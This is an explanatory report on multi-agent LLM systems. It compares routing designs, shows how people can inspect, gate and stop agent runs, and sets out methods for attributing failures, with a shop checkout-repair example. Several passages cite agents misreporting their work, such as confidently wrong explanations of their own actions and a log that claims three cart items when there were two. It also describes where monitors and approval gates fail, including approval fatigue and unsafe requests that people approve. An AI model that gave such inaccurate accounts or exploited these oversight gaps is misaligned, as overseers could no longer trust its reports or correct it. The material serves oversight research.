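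Success rates can also fail to reflect harmful side effects. Researchers at Anthropic simulated a consultancy and a software team in which agents had different roles. These teams produced more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent. The study compared whole teams with one agent, so something other than the roles may have caused the difference.

### When the agents serve different people

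In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each work for a different person but share a resource. In one environment, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent run jobs overnight, and the shared token budget was too small for all of them. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible result. A single agent that served everyone scored 64 percent with Opus 5 and 32 percent with Sonnet 5. Teams of agents that could message each other scored 30 percent with Opus 5 and 12 percent with Sonnet 5.

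Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead with no jobs of its own raised the score by 13 to 57 percentage points across all team sizes, both when only the lead could change jobs and when it could only advise. With an added instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, the lead's team also beat the single agent when there were four or eight users.

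That last comparison is not quite fair, because the lead and the single agent had different instructions. The researchers told every lead to favour the jobs with the most benefit per token over an equal split, while the single agent's request ended with "Do your best for everyone". The lead's advantage could therefore come from clearer priorities.

Paliskara and colleagues separated leadership from priorities in another environment, where four agents had to get code changes tested and merged before a deadline. The table gives the value of the merged changes, as a share of the best possible plan, in the hardest of three scenarios:

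| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for all four users | 79% | 79% |
| Team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team that knows the priority order | 97% | 67% |
| Team and lead that know the order | 45% | 67% |
| Same, and the lead drops the lowest priority at once | 95% | 96% |

Adding a lead without guidance made results worse. A stated priority order improved results without any lead, and adding a lead to a team that already knew the order didn't improve them further. Averaged over the three scenarios, the lead lowered Opus 5's result from about 96 to 76 percent and left Sonnet 5's at 83 percent. The lead's team was effective because it dropped the lowest priority immediately. Some of these results come from only five runs per scenario, so the exact figures are unreliable.

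Rules also did better than a lead when agents placed group orders, such as a shared restaurant meal. The researchers reran cases in which a team had ignored one user's request. When only a lead could place the order, Opus 5 honoured the request in 47 percent of the reruns, about the same as the 46 percent without the change. When code blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages, it did so in 73 percent.

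The agents in the checkout repair all work toward the same outcome, so routing only has to find the agent best suited to the next step. When agents serve different users, they also need a way to decide whose request takes priority. A priority order or a lead with authority can settle that, but neither would help the checkout team find out whether the tax rate is wrong. The study therefore gives better evidence about settling competing requests than about dividing up a shared job.

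### What a fair three-way test would hold constant

None of these experiments compares fixed rules, a central controller and predefined roles under the same conditions. A fair test could give all three designs the same triage, developer, tester and release agents, with the same model, tools and permissions, and vary only the method of choosing the next agent.

Each agent should also receive the same information under every design. If the controller's tester received the customer's full report and the rule-based tester received a summary, the experiment would partly measure the value of the full report. In a second round, the information could vary by design, since writing good assignments may be one of a controller's main strengths.

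A fair comparison should apply the same checks to all three designs before release, such as testing orders with and without a discount code. It should also give each design the same total budget, including the tokens that the controller spends on routing, because a rule-based team could spend those tokens on another test. It should measure token use, price and running time separately, because parallel workers can save time but cost more. It should also include a single agent with the same total budget, since one agent with good instructions can often replace a team.

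A fair comparison must also control preparation, because a programmer who has seen the test cases can write rules that handle all of them. The designers of each system should have the same practice cases and the same number of hours to write rules, prompts and job descriptions, and they should finish before anyone selects the test cases. The test cases should include some that the rule writers are unlikely to anticipate, such as an order with a manufacturer's coupon, and some where the tax rate really is wrong.

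The scoring should use orders that the agents never see. It should count wrong releases separately from repairs handed to a person, because otherwise a design could look safe by handing over every repair. To measure how errors spread, the researchers could plant the same false claim at the same point in each design and record the mistakes that agents make on their own.

Finally, researchers would need nearly 390 independent runs of each design to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in success from 50 to 60 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Running the same cases under all three designs could reduce that number, but 20 tasks per design would be far too few.

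## What people can inspect and stop before and during a run

Someone at the online shop has to be able to see what the agents are doing and stop them before they damage the live shop, so success rates and costs aren't enough to choose a routing design. Whether a design allows this depends on five separate questions, and it can do well on one and badly on another.

| Question | Fixed rules | Central controller | Predefined roles |
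|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person know the route before the run? | Yes, as a list of possible routes | No, only the available workers and any limits | Mostly, if the roles have a fixed order |
| Does the system record each decision with its inputs? | Yes, if the code logs the fields and the rule that matched | It can record what the controller read and chose, but not what caused the choice | It keeps the documents, but often not the discussion behind them |
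| Can a person replay the decision? | Yes, from the recorded fields | Only roughly, since a new run may go differently | The order of work, but not the work itself |
| How much must a person read? | About a line per decision | The controller's messages, then some workers' logs | About one document per handoff |
| Is there a fixed place to stop the work? | Yes, on any link | Only if ordinary code checks the controller's calls | Yes, between two roles |

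### Counting routes and messages

Three two-way branches in a row give 2³ = 8 possible routes. A person can read all eight before the run and check that none of them skips testing. A controller that chooses among five workers for ten steps has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible routes. That count leaves out differences in the instructions it gives the workers.

The state machine for the checkout repair contains a loop, but its limit on failed tests allows only 13 routes, where a route is the sequence of agents and the place where the work ends. Three routes end in a completed release, each after a passing test, and the other ten end with a person. The list of routes can't show whether the test was any good.

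A team can also guarantee that all of a controller's routes meet a requirement without listing them. For example, if ordinary code blocks every release that lacks a passing test, testing will precede release on all 9.8 million routes that include one.

How much a person has to read depends on the topology. Ten workers around a hub exchange 20 messages a round, ten assignments and ten reports. Ten agents in a mesh exchange 90 if each writes separately to every other agent. At 150 words per message and an average reading speed of 238 words per minute, a person needs about 13 minutes to read a round from the hub and 57 minutes to read one from the mesh. A shared chat is much easier to follow than separate messages in a mesh, because each agent posts once per round and the person reads only ten posts.

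People can't read the output of even one busy agent as fast as the agent produces it. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents that produce 34 to 47 tokens per second, while an average adult reads about 5. A supervisor therefore has to rely on summaries or samples.

### Replaying a decision

To replay a routing decision, a person needs a record of the task, the information the router received, the agents it could choose from and the version of the rules or model. Fixed rules give the same route when the person enters the recorded fields again, but a controller may choose differently. If a controller has a 95 percent chance of repeating its earlier choice at each of ten steps, it has about a 60 percent chance of repeating the whole route.

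Replaying the recorded messages shows what the controller did in that run. To find out whether it would do the same again, a team has to run the same task several times and compare the runs.

### One place to look

A controller makes this comparison easier because all assignments and results pass through it. Its messages form a single sequence that shows what it requested at each step and whether it accepted the result. In a mesh, a person would have to piece together the same history from many conversations between agents.

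Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *InconLens*, use this sequence to build a visual map of repeated runs. Their tool works as follows:

1. It takes the controller's messages from each run and leaves out the workers' detailed logs.
2. It splits the messages wherever their meaning changes sharply, which suggests that the controller has moved on to a new goal.
3. A language model summarises each part as a milestone, such as "found the exchange rate", and the tool merges milestones that are nearly the same.
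4. A developer corrects the list by renaming, splitting, merging or deleting milestones.
5. The tool draws the runs as bands that flow from one milestone to the next. Green bands succeeded, red ones failed, and orange ones failed at first but recovered. Wider bands represent more runs.

From a band, the developer can open the agents' actions and then the original logs. In a case study, a developer examined five runs in which Magentic-One tried to rebalance an investment portfolio but never finished. The map led her to a step where some runs kept searching the same websites while others switched to writing a program to fetch the data. The controller's messages showed her where to look, but she had to open a worker's log to find that the websites had blocked the browsing agent with a test meant to keep out bots.

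There is little evidence that the tool helps people. Five developers advised on its design, and one of them carried out the case study. Five other experts then tried it for about 70 minutes each on the same portfolio task and rated the mental demand at 2.8 out of 7. They said it saved time, but Yan and colleagues didn't compare it with ordinary logs or measure how many faults people found. The tool works only on systems with a central controller. Its map can contain errors because a language model judges whether each run reached a milestone.

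#### Stated reasons

A controller often gives a reason for its choice, but that reason may not be what produced the choice. The same model generates the reason as more text, and nothing in that process forces it to match the actual cause. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies on this problem. A developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) estimated that an agent's explanations of its actions were wrong about 10 percent of the time, and said the agent sounded very confident regardless.

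Suppose the controller assigns the checkout bug to the developer agent and gives as its reason that the tax rate looks too high. It might have chosen the developer only because that agent came first in its list of workers. The shop could test this by reordering the list, or by deleting the customer's remark about the tax rate, and running the step several times. If the controller still picks the developer without the remark, the stated reason was not necessary for the choice.

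A record made outside the controller shows what it did more reliably than the controller's own plan. In the retailer's chatbot, Microsoft placed a gateway between the coordinators and the agents they call. The gateway checks credentials and traces requests, so the trace shows which agents a coordinator called, even if its plan listed different ones.

### Readable documents with missing checks

Predefined roles leave a person much less to read. A work order, a code change and a test report might take up three pages, and each has a clear author and purpose. But these documents mostly describe what the agents did, so they don't list the checks that nobody made. If the tester agent writes "All tests passed" after trying only the customer's order, the reader has to notice that the agent didn't test the order without a discount code.

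People often miss such gaps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to use Magentic-UI, an interface to an agent that browses the web. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

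In a second study, participants saw finished answers with one of three kinds of summary. They recognised wrong answers 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a text that cited evidence, and 65 percent with a list of requirements and assumptions. Several people who accepted a wrong answer said the process looked reasonable. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but it makes sense that a list of requirements helps, because it can include a line for something the agent didn't do.

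A third study gave 12 new participants a display built around such a list. They found errors faster than with the ordinary trace, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77 percent with the display and 73 percent with the trace. They were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The display put a green tick next to each requirement that the agent's own trace marked as met, which may have reassured them.

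For the checkout, it would therefore be safer for ordinary code to fill in the list. The code can compare the orders that the work order requires with those in the test log, and write "not tested" next to any that are missing.

### Rules that trigger each other

On a message bus, each rule is easy to read by itself. The tester agent starts when a "code changed" message arrives, and the release agent starts when a "tests passed" message arrives. If another team adds an agent that checks spelling on product pages and also publishes "tests passed" when it finishes, the release agent might release a checkout change that nobody has tested. Each team's rules are sensible by themselves, so to find the fault, either team would have to read the other team's rules too.

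Timing adds to the difficulty. If five agents react to the same event, their replies can arrive in 5! = 120 different orders, so a rule that acts on the first reply could behave differently from run to run.

Anthropic notes that when one alert sets off a cascade across five agents, people need careful logging to work out what happened, and that a controller's sequence of decisions is easier to follow. A common remedy is to give every message two identifiers, one for the original report and one for the message that triggered it. The shop could then collect all the messages about one repair and draw them as a tree. The release agent could also ignore any "tests passed" message that carries a different report's identifier.

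Holding all new messages on a message bus prevents further handoffs, but an agent that has already started can keep using its tools. To stop that agent, the program has to end its process or withdraw its permissions. The same is true of a controller's workers, which may carry on after someone pauses the controller.

### Supervising several agents at once

Zhou (2025) points out in *OrchVis* that researchers had given little attention to how people oversee teams of agents. Studies from 2026 begin to address this, but none compares rules, controllers and roles.

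Long and colleagues tested a supervision tool with 16 developers who ran several coding agents in parallel. The agents didn't route work to each other, so the developer acted as the controller. The tool helped divide up the tasks, kept a log of each agent and showed on a dashboard which agents needed attention. On average, developers completed 5.7 of 6 tasks with the tool and 4.2 without it, and the largest number of agents they ran at once was 3.3 with the tool and 2.3 without it.

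They also rated themselves much better at noticing when an agent had finished or needed help. But their sense of control rose only from 3.9 to 4.3 out of 7, and their rating of how well their interventions redirected the agents rose only from 3.9 to 4.1. Neither change was statistically significant. Some developers said tracking the agents by hand had helped them remember what each one was doing. A dashboard can show that the developer agent is busy, but the supervisor still has to look at the code to see that it is changing the wrong thing.

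Better displays help people find facts in a trace. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) had eight people answer questions about recorded runs, such as how long an agent spent on a task. With the new display they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145, and accuracy rose from 80 to 93 percent, although one participant's very low score with the older display accounts for part of that rise. The questions were about what the agent did, which is easier to determine than whether it was right.

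Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025 and found that they rarely monitored agents during a run. Most gave their agents small tasks and reviewed the results afterwards. Some took the agent's plan as a description of what it had done, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer said that an agent rarely recovered when redirected mid-task, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Twelve of the 17 worked at one company, and people with longer-running agents may have developed other habits since then.

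A stop button is of little use if nobody is watching, so the system has to stop by itself wherever a person's decision matters.

### Approval gates

An approval gate is a point where the program pauses and continues only after a person agrees. LangChain's documentation describes how a programmer can set a pause before or after a named step in LangGraph. Microsoft gives the example of a fraud-detection workflow in which a high-risk assessment leads to a review step. The program saves its state, waits for an analyst to approve or reject the recommendation, and then continues from the saved point.

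LangChain warns that when LangGraph resumes, it reruns the paused step from the beginning. If that step emailed the customer before the pause, the customer will get the email twice, so the gate should come before any action with outside effects. When several gates are open at once, LangChain has programmers match each answer to its request's identifier. Otherwise, a person who approves one release could accidentally start another.

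A controller can also decide when to pause for human input. Microsoft allows this in designs where a controller manages a group of agents. This helps when unexpected questions arise, such as what a customer's vague request means. But a controller that confidently labels a tax rate as wrong may lower it without pausing, so ordinary code should require approval before dangerous actions.

#### How many gates

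More gates catch errors earlier but take more of people's time. Suppose a repair has ten steps, each with a 5 percent chance of going wrong, and the agents must redo everything from the first wrong step. With a check only at the end, they redo about 2.4 steps on average. With another check after step five, they redo about 1.4. The extra check saves roughly one step, so it is worthwhile only if that step is worth more than the time the person spends checking. This assumes that the person notices every error and each repair succeeds.

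In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) used a more detailed model of this trade-off to decide when an agent should ask for confirmation. In a test with 48 people, checks during the task cut completion time by 13.5 percent compared with a single check at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred them. The model minimises time, so it doesn't cover irreversible mistakes. A gate before the release is worth having even if it saves no time, because customers start paying the new prices immediately.

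Too many approval requests can make all of them useless because people stop reading them carefully. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of approval requests, and only 3 read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do. Approving a whole plan instead of each step reduces the number of requests, but the person then has to trust that the agents will follow the plan.

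#### What to show the person

An action can look harmless when a person sees it without the earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is right, but several steps earlier the agent had copied the full invoices into that file.

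The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject such requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
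| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Also stating the combined effect may have helped further, but with only 20 people per screen, the difference between 32.5 and 24.2 percent could be chance. Stating the combined effect gave no advantage when the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

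Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also rejected 14 percent of the safe ones, which would matter more in ordinary use. If 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, they would stop about 8 of those 10 and reject about 140 safe ones. But people who almost never see an unsafe request would probably approve more of both kinds.

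### A mixed design for the checkout repair

A common mixed design has a fixed outer workflow with approval gates, a model controller inside one stage, and agents whose roles limit their tools. The checkout repair could work like this:

1. Ordinary code receives the customer's report and makes a copy of the shop for the agents to work on.
2. A controller runs the repair stage. It can call the triage, developer and tester agents in any order, up to six times.
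3. When the controller reports that the repair is ready, ordinary code runs the required orders on the changed copy. If a total is wrong, the work goes back to the controller, at most three times, and then to a person.
4. The program pauses and shows a person the proposed release.
5. If the person approves, the release agent puts that version into the live shop.

Only the release agent can change the live shop, and it can't edit the code. The controller therefore can't release anything, even a repair it rates as almost certainly right.

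With three agents and six calls, the controller has 3⁶ = 729 possible routes. The person doesn't need to predict which one it will take, because they all lead to the same tests and the same gate. The controller can choose which agents to call while the cause of the fault is unknown, but the steps that could harm customers stay predictable.

Ordinary code at the gate can also stop some unsafe actions before a person sees them. Hossain and colleagues tested a program that tracks where each file's contents came from and blocks actions that break the user's limits. With one small open model, the program reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 43 to 5 percent, while the number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. The program did worse when parts of the tool-call record were missing, so it needs software that logs every call.

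At step 4, the person at the shop might see this:

| On the screen | Checkout repair |
|---|---|
| Customer's report | Charged 90 dollars, expected 88. The customer blames the tax rate (unconfirmed) |
| Exact change | The code calculates tax on the price after all discounts. The tax rate stays at 10 percent |
| Effect on customers | Orders with a discount code will cost less. Orders without one will cost the same |
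| Tests | With a discount code: 88 dollars. Without: 110 dollars. With a manufacturer's coupon: **not tested** |
| Evidence | Links to the code change, the test log and the controller's messages |
| Choices | Approve, send back or stop the repair |

The untested manufacturer's coupon is a good reason to send the repair back. Tax on orders with these coupons is due on the full price, so a customer who uses a 20-dollar coupon on 100 dollars of goods should pay 90 dollars, including 10 in tax. The changed code would charge 88 because it taxes only the discounted price. A person who saw only "All tests passed. Release the checkout fix?" would have had no reason to object.

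The "not tested" line appears only if the program has a list of the discounts the shop accepts and compares it with the test log. The person's approval should apply only to the version on the screen. If the developer agent changes the code afterwards, the program has to run the tests and ask for approval again, or the release agent could put an unapproved version into the live shop.

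## Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

Even with tests and an approval gate, a wrong repair can reach customers. The shop then has to identify the agent and the step that caused the failure, a task called failure attribution. This is harder than noticing the failure, because an early mistake can look reasonable until several agents have built on it.

### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, propose a test. Take a failed run, replace one step with a correct one, leave everything before it unchanged, and let the agents continue from there. If the run now succeeds, the original step was a decisive error. The cause of the failure is the earliest such step:

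*t*\* = min { *t* : correcting step *t* makes the run succeed }

The responsible agent is the one that acted at step *t*\*. Here is the test applied to a checkout repair in which the customer's explanation misled the team:

| Step | What the agent did | Corrected step | Would the run succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Triage | Recorded the fault as "settings" | Check the tax rate and name the calculation as the fault | Yes |
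| 2. Developer | Lowered the tax rate to 8 percent | Correct the calculation | Yes |
| 3. Tester | Tried only the customer's order and reported a pass | Also try an order without a discount code | Probably, because a failed test sends the work back |
| 4. Release | Put the change into the live shop | Refuse the release | No, the shop still overcharges the customer |

The triage agent made the earliest decisive error. The release agent acted last and its step caused the damage, but it can't edit the code, so no other action it could have taken would have produced a correct checkout. The customer's false explanation came before all four steps, but it is part of the task, not an agent's action.

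Sometimes the last agent is at fault, especially when it combines other agents' answers. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen and colleagues cite a test on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. At least one agent had the right answer in 95.5 percent of cases, but the combined answer was right in only 87.4 percent, a gap that a better final step would have been enough to close.

#### Blaming the agent that should have noticed

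Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is explicitly assigned to catch a mistake and misses it, they hold that agent responsible, because the run could still have recovered until then.

Under this rule, the tester agent is at fault for the checkout failure if its role includes trying orders with and without a discount code. If its role is only to repeat the customer's order, it did its job and triage is at fault. The wording of a role can therefore change which agent is blamed for the same trace. The shop should probably correct both agents, since better triage would prevent this mistake and a better test would catch others too.

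People also disagree when they apply the same rule. Before they discussed their differences, the experts who labelled traces for Chen, Wang and colleagues had agreement scores of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that allows for such ambiguity and includes the annotators' reasons.

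#### Failures without a guilty agent, and lucky reruns

Some failures come from the task itself, and *Verifying the Verifiers* lists ambiguous specifications, unreliable tests and broken environments as causes. If the shop's required total were wrong, a correct repair would fail the test, and blaming the developer agent would teach it to write worse code.

Agents may act differently each time they run, so a rerun can succeed by chance after a correction to a step that wasn't the decisive error. Suppose 30 percent of reruns succeed without any correction. If someone tries ten corrections that have no effect, with one rerun each, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97 percent, and they would wrongly call that step decisive. A fair test needs several reruns with the correction and several without it.

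### Fourteen kinds of failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied how teams fail rather than at which step. They collected traces from seven systems, including MetaGPT, ChatDev and Magentic-One, and developed MAST, a list of 14 failure modes.

Three people labelled the same 15 traces with the list and reached an agreement of 0.88. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full set of 1,642 traces, and its agreement with human labels was 0.77. The often-quoted 0.88 therefore shows that people can apply the definitions consistently, but it doesn't describe the labels behind these shares:

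| Group | Failure modes, as a share of all labelled failures |
|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) |
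| Verification (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The tester agent's single order would count as an incomplete check. That label suggests a remedy but doesn't show whether the failure began with the tester or triage.

The systems failed in quite different ways. AppWorld's agents, arranged in a star around one controller, often stopped too early, while HyperAgent, which also has a central planner, tended to repeat steps and check results incorrectly. But most of the systems worked on different tasks, so we can't infer from their failures how a controller affects a team.

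Cemri and colleagues ran MetaGPT and ChatDev on the same programming tasks. MetaGPT had 60 to 68 percent fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two groups, but about one and a half times as many verification failures. ChatDev may have had fewer verification failures because it has separate phases for review and testing. Both systems use predefined roles, so this comparison can't separate the effects of roles from those of controllers either.

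Individual cases suggest that the arrangement of agents matters. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting chain whose later stages settled on a confident probability without checking whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. In another case, agents that criticised each other's forecasts persuaded a correct minority to abandon its view.

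The list may also fit some teams poorly. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), MAST comes from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Three of its failure modes, including the most common one, step repetition, don't arise in the same form when each agent keeps its context private. Teams of such agents have other problems, like never discovering that one of their agents has the ability they need.

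### How often automated methods find the cause

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, the first widely used benchmark for failure attribution, from 184 failures in 127 systems. People labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. In 2025, automated methods correctly identified the agent in at most 53.5 percent of cases and the step in at most 14.2 percent.

Part of the difficulty came from the logs, which contained what each agent wrote but not what it had read. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 percent of these failures from the logs alone. For their own benchmark, TraceElephant, they recorded the full input to every step, along with the prompts and the set-up of the team. It has 220 failed traces from three systems:

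- **Captain-Agent**, whose controller assembles a new team for each task
- **Magentic-One**, whose controller directs a fixed team
- **SWE-Agent**, a single coding agent whose planning and tool-use modules count as separate components

The main method identified the right agent in 66 percent of cases and the right step in 30 percent when it had the full record. Without the inputs and the set-up, those figures fell to 54 and 17 percent. A team that wants to diagnose failures later should therefore save what each agent received, even if nobody reads it during the run.

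Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, report some of the best recent results for finding the step. They feed a trace to an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, and record its internal activations at each step. A small trained network then ranks the steps by how likely each is to be the cause. The table compares its first choice with a random guess and with GPT-5.6 Luna reading the trace step by step:

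| Failed traces | Random guess | GPT-5.6 Luna | ReCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically built teams | 16.4% | 32.0% | 45.4% |
| Who&When, hand-built teams | 5.8% | 19.0% | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 12.6% | 29.4% | 35.7% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 5.9% | 15.9% | 27.0% |
| AFTraj-2K | 11.5% | 54.4% | 84.1% |
| Who&When Pro, text tasks | 25.7% | 63.6% | 91.4% |

The first four rows better indicate how ReCast would do on an unfamiliar system, because for the last two it trained on other traces from the same benchmark. *Who&When Pro* also created its 12,326 failures artificially, each time exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error. This makes the correct label certain, but an injected error may be easier to recognise than one an agent makes by itself. A random guess is right about a quarter of the time, so most of the traces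 must also offer few steps to choose from.

Real failed runs can be much longer. *LongRCA Bench* contains 1,140 naturally occurring failures, and in two of its software examples, the causes are at steps 52 and 76.

No method is best in every setting. On Magentic-One, a replay method tested by Chen, Wang and colleagues found the step that caused the failure in 33.0 percent of cases when given the task's correct answer and in 27.5 percent without it. ReCast, at 27.0 percent, did not improve on either result.

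Judging these methods by a single guess understates their usefulness. On Captain-Agent, the step that caused the failure was among ReCast's top five guesses in 78 percent of traces, so a person could start by checking those five steps. Zhang et al. (2026), in *AgenTracer*, trained a small model to find errors and gave its feedback to existing systems, including MetaGPT. The systems' performance rose by 4.8 to 14.2 percent, even though the model's first guess is the wrong step more than half the time on Who&When.

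### Four ways to search a trace

A model can look for the decisive error in several ways:

- **Whole trace:** it reads everything at once and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** it reads a growing portion of the trace and stops at the first step it judges to be the decisive error.
- **Halves:** it decides which half contains the error, then splits that half, until one step is left.
- **Replay:** it picks a likely step, changes it and runs the agents again from there.

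Chen, Wang and colleagues compared these methods on TraceElephant. They also tried an agent that looks up parts of the trace as it needs them, and gave this agent the ability to replay steps:

| Method | Right agent | Right step | Right step without the task's correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 62.2% | 28.1% | 22.7% |
| Step by step | 60.9% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| Halves | 38.9% | 12.9% | 9.1% |
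| Agent that searches the trace | 65.9% | 30.3% | 26.1% |
| Same agent with replay | 66.7% | 33.3% | 27.6% |

Binary search works well in ordinary debugging, where a test reliably shows which half contains the fault. Here the model has to guess which half, and one wrong guess permanently rules out the step that caused the failure. A trace of 32 steps takes five guesses, so a model with an 80 percent chance of getting each guess right would find the step only about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵).

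The three methods also process different amounts of text. If all 32 steps are equally long, reading the whole trace means processing 32 steps, while searching by halves means processing 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 62. Going step by step and stopping at step 20 means processing 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210. Zhang and colleagues measured about 17,000 tokens per failure for reading the whole trace, 35,000 for searching by halves and 88,000 for going step by step.

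Studies disagree on whether the extra reading improves accuracy. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that reading the whole trace was best for naming the agent and going step by step was best for naming the step. On TraceElephant, reading the whole trace was better for both. Chen, Wang and colleagues suspect that repeatedly reading long traces gave the models more input than they could handle. But when Jin, Wang and colleagues tested three newer models on the six sets of traces in the earlier table, going step by step found the right step more often in all 18 comparisons. Newer models may handle long inputs better, or the two groups may have presented the traces differently.

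Replay is the only one of the four methods that tests a correction. Its gain in the table is small, at three percentage points, or about seven of the 220 traces, but the method used only single-step replays and simple checks.

A replay also has to restore the environment as it was at the chosen step. In the checkout repair, the developer agent has already lowered the tax rate to 8 percent. If the shop replayed triage against its current settings, the triage agent would find a rate that is now wrong and could correctly blame it. The replay needs a copy of the shop that has the old rate and code and cannot charge real customers.

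### What each routing design contributes

With fixed rules, the log for the checkout would show that the triage agent recorded the fault as "settings" and that a rule therefore sent the work to the developer agent. If a field is wrong, the next step is to check the agent that filled it in. If the fields are right but the route is wrong, the rule is at fault.

An automated method may be unable to trace a failure to a badly written release rule. ReCast considers only model actions as possible causes, so it could never identify such a rule, even when stricter code would have prevented the failure.

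A controller's plan and its revisions show how the team's understanding changed. In a task ledger like Magentic-One's, the shop could look for the first version that lists the customer's explanation as a fact instead of a guess. This works only if the program saves every version, because the final ledger shows the mistake but not when it first appeared.

Early mistakes by a controller are hard to find even in a full trace. Chen, Wang and colleagues' method found 8 percent of Magentic-One's early decisive steps, 19 percent of the middle ones and 52 percent of the late ones. A bad first plan may do no visible harm until a worker fails much later, when the worker appears to be at fault.

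They attributed 18 to 29 percent of failures to the component that plans or directs the work and, in most cases, more than half to the components that browse the web, edit code or otherwise act on the outside world. The controller's share is much smaller than the two-thirds that Zhu and colleagues found, but the studies covered different tasks and divided responsibility differently.

When agents have predefined roles, the documents they produce have a named author. If the manager signed a work order that names the tax rate as the cause, the shop can compare it with the customer's report and see that the manager dropped the word "unconfirmed". The signature identifies who issued the claim, but the manager may have copied it from a discussion that the system didn't keep. The log should record which version of each document an agent read, or the developer agent may get the blame for following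 a work order that the manager later corrected.

### Rebuilding the history of a claim

The message-checking layer that Xie and colleagues built tracks single claims while the agents work. A team can build a similar record from old logs, with a model doing most of the reading:

1. Split each message, document and tool result into single claims, and note the author, the step and the place in the log.
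2. Group claims that mean the same thing, even if the wording differs.
3. Link each claim to the earlier claims its author had received, and mark whether it repeats, changes, rejects or relies on them.
4. Start at the wrong result and follow the links backwards.
5. At each link, compare the claim with the evidence available at the time.

For the failed checkout repair, the record might look like this:

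| Claim | Author | Relies on | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The tax rate is too high | Customer | – | None given |
| B. The fault is in the settings | Triage | A | The settings show the correct rate, 10 percent |
| C. A rate of 8 percent fixes the fault | Developer | B | The customer's order comes to 88 dollars |
| D. The change passes | Tester | C | One order with a discount code |
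| E. The change is ready for release | Release | D | The tester's verdict |

Tracing back from E leads to B, where the team adopted the customer's guess as its diagnosis although the settings contradicted it. The row for D also shows that the test was missing. The record therefore identifies both agents that might be blamed under the two attribution rules, and a replay can show whether correcting either one would have made the repair succeed.

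How reliable the links are depends on what the log records. If it contains only outputs, the order of the messages can't show whether the tester agent took the explanation from triage or directly from the customer's report. A careful record would mark such a link as possible and keep the original wording next to it, since the model can also group claims that differ in an important detail. Assumptions that no agent wrote down are even harder to trace. If a developer agent assumes, without saying so, that every discount lowers the taxable price, the log will contain code that mishandles manufacturers' coupons but no claim that explains the error.

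### Attribution across designs

None of these studies compares, on the same task, how easily people or models find the cause of a failure under fixed rules, a central controller and predefined roles. Qi and colleagues note that earlier surveys paid little attention to how a team's structure affects which failures one can observe and attribute.

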